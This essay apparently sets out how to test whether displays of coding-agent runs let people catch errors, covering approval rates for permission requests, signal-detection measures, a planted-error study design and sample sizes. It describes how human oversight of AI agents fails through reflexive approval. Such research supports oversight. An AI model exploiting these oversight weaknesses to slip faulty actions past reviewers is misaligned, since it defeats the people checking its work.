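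Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command or take another action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex. That may be right, but users who read each request carefully would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

Planting an error can help test whether a display lets people check the work. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command, although its text was on the screen. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

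The result is a reason to be wary of repetitive displays, but it has limits. Anthropic published it to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so some of the 143 may have rejected the dangerous one without recognising that it was dangerous.

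### Four quantities to measure together

A useful test needs four figures for each display:

- **Catch rate:** the share of faulty runs that people reject.
- **False-rejection rate:** the share of correct runs that people reject.
- **Time per judgement:** the time from opening a run to deciding, whether or not the decision is right.
- **Confidence when wrong:** how sure people are when they accept a faulty run.

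Catch rate can mislead on its own because people who reject everything catch every error. Speed and the rate of rejecting good work can also mislead, since people who accept everything do well on both. Average confidence when wrong can mislead too. If a better display helps people catch the errors they already had doubts about, only the errors they never suspected remain, so their average confidence when wrong rises even though they make fewer mistakes.

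Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out a signal among noise, combines the first two figures. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the false-rejection rate, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well people tell faulty runs from correct ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they want before they reject a run, and a negative value means they reject readily.

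The three displays below are invented. The column for correct judgements assumes that half the runs are faulty.

| Display | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | *d′* | *c* | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | 0.41 | 73% |
| B | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | −0.60 | 72% |

People can tell good runs from bad about equally well with all three displays. Display C only makes them more suspicious, which raises the catch rate, so a designer who measured only that rate would choose it.

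Which display is best depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is, as the appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs are faulty, that missing an error loses an hour, and that rejecting a good run loses 20 minutes. Mistakes then lose about 8 hours with display A and 15 with display C. If missing an error loses ten hours instead, C is the better display, with 24 hours lost compared with 44 for A.

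Such shifts can happen without a clear change in accuracy. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who received an AI recommendation did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from those who didn't, but they needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but had no effect on their criterion. People who received only a recommendation were also the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle, so a comparison of speed and accuracy would have made that design look best.

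More detail can also make reviewers reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The researchers varied only the amount of checking reported in the accompanying trace, keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. The models caught nearly every error at every level of detail. But the most affected model wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when there was no trace and 96% with the most elaborate one. Two of the five models hardly changed. People may react differently, but a test that counted only caught errors would have missed the rise in wrong rejections.

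### A test with recorded runs

A team could use a checklist with items such as whether its display can show file paths. Cursor would pass this item, although its users have to open one group after another to see the paths. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes checklists as simple but potentially ineffective, and tests with people as expensive. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes controlled studies with planted errors and a record of what people checked.

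For coding agents, such a study could compare a default view that shows counts with one that shows named targets:

1. **Record 12 tasks in two versions.** One version is correct, and the other differs only by a planted error that the closing message doesn't reveal. Four tasks get each type of error:

| Where the error is visible | Example |
|---|---|
| Only in a target | The agent reads `date_format.py` instead of `date_formats.py` |
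| Only in a diff | The new assertion accepts any date |
| Only in a result | `pytest` reports that it skipped the 14 date tests |

2. **Build both displays from the same recordings.** People can open every step in either display, so only the default view differs.

3. **Give each person one display.** They see each task once, six in the correct version and six in the faulty one, with two errors of each type. Across participants, every version appears equally often in both displays. Nobody learns in advance how many runs are faulty.

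4. **Ask for a decision, a reason and a confidence rating.** The reason shows whether someone who rejected a faulty run had found the planted error. Chen and colleagues made the same check and found that 98% of their models' catches named the right fault. If people can answer "can't tell", the team should decide beforehand how to score it. In one of the Magentic-UI studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realised only during the sessions that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer for several tasks.

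5. **Log which rows people open.** If they miss an error without opening its row, the default view gave them too little reason to look. If they open the row and still miss it, showing it by default won't be enough.

Named targets should raise the catch rate mainly for errors visible in a target. If the rate rises equally for all three types of error, people may just have become more suspicious. The false-rejection rate will help test this.

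The participants should be programmers with time to get to know the project, because novices would have little chance of recognising the retired module. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

If half the runs contain errors, participants see far more errors than most people do at work, and they will probably look harder as they keep finding them. The test can therefore compare two displays, but it will tend to overstate how many errors people would catch with either one in daily use. Making errors rarer means collecting more judgements. To get 300 judgements of faulty runs, a team needs 600 in total if half the runs are faulty, and 3,000 if one in ten is.

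### How many judgements it takes

Suppose the true catch rate is 60% with one display and 75% with the other. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), with a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists. The number of independent judgements of faulty runs needed for each display is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

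The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.60 and *p*₂ = 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150.

Several judgements by one person are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. If each person judges *m* faulty runs, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between people. With six faulty runs each and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 2. Each display then needs 300 judgements from 50 people, so the whole test takes 100 people. At four minutes per run, each of them spends about 50 minutes judging. The tasks differ in difficulty as well, and the analysis has to allow for this. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgements but treated their 19 tasks as the units of analysis, because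 many judgements of one task say little about others.

The numbers needed for other questions vary widely:

| Question | Independent judgements per display |
|---|---|
| Does the catch rate rise from 60% to 90%? | About 30 |
| Does it rise from 60% to 70%? | About 350 |
| Does the false-rejection rate rise from 10% to 20%? | About 200 |
| Is the catch rate, 75% with both displays, no more than 10 points lower with the shorter one? | About 300 |
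| Do checks take 130 seconds instead of 168, with a standard deviation of 57? | About 37 |

A team that wants to hide more of an agent's work has to decide before the test how large a drop in people's ability to check that work it would accept, because failing to find a difference in a small test doesn't show that the shorter display is as good.

### What 12 to 14 people can show

The last row of the table uses the times from the HANSEL study. Its 14 participants correctly completed 42 checks with source links and 46 with HANSEL, enough to show a difference in time. But they made only 28 judgements of wrong answers with each display, far too few to compare catch rates, and the final Magentic-UI study, with 12 participants, had only 24. If the true catch rates were 60% and 75%, studies of these sizes would detect the difference only about one time in five.

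If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% interval for HANSEL's effect on the catch rate runs from 18 points worse to 32 points better. For the Magentic-UI checklist, it runs from about 28 points worse to 28 points better. The true intervals may be somewhat narrower, because each participant used both displays, which removes some of the differences between people. They would still be too wide to show whether either display helps people catch errors.

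Small studies are much better at finding out what goes wrong. If a feature of the display misleads a quarter of its users, it has a 97% chance of misleading at least one of 12 participants, and a researcher who is watching can ask why. A team can fix such problems before recruiting 100 new people for the comparison.
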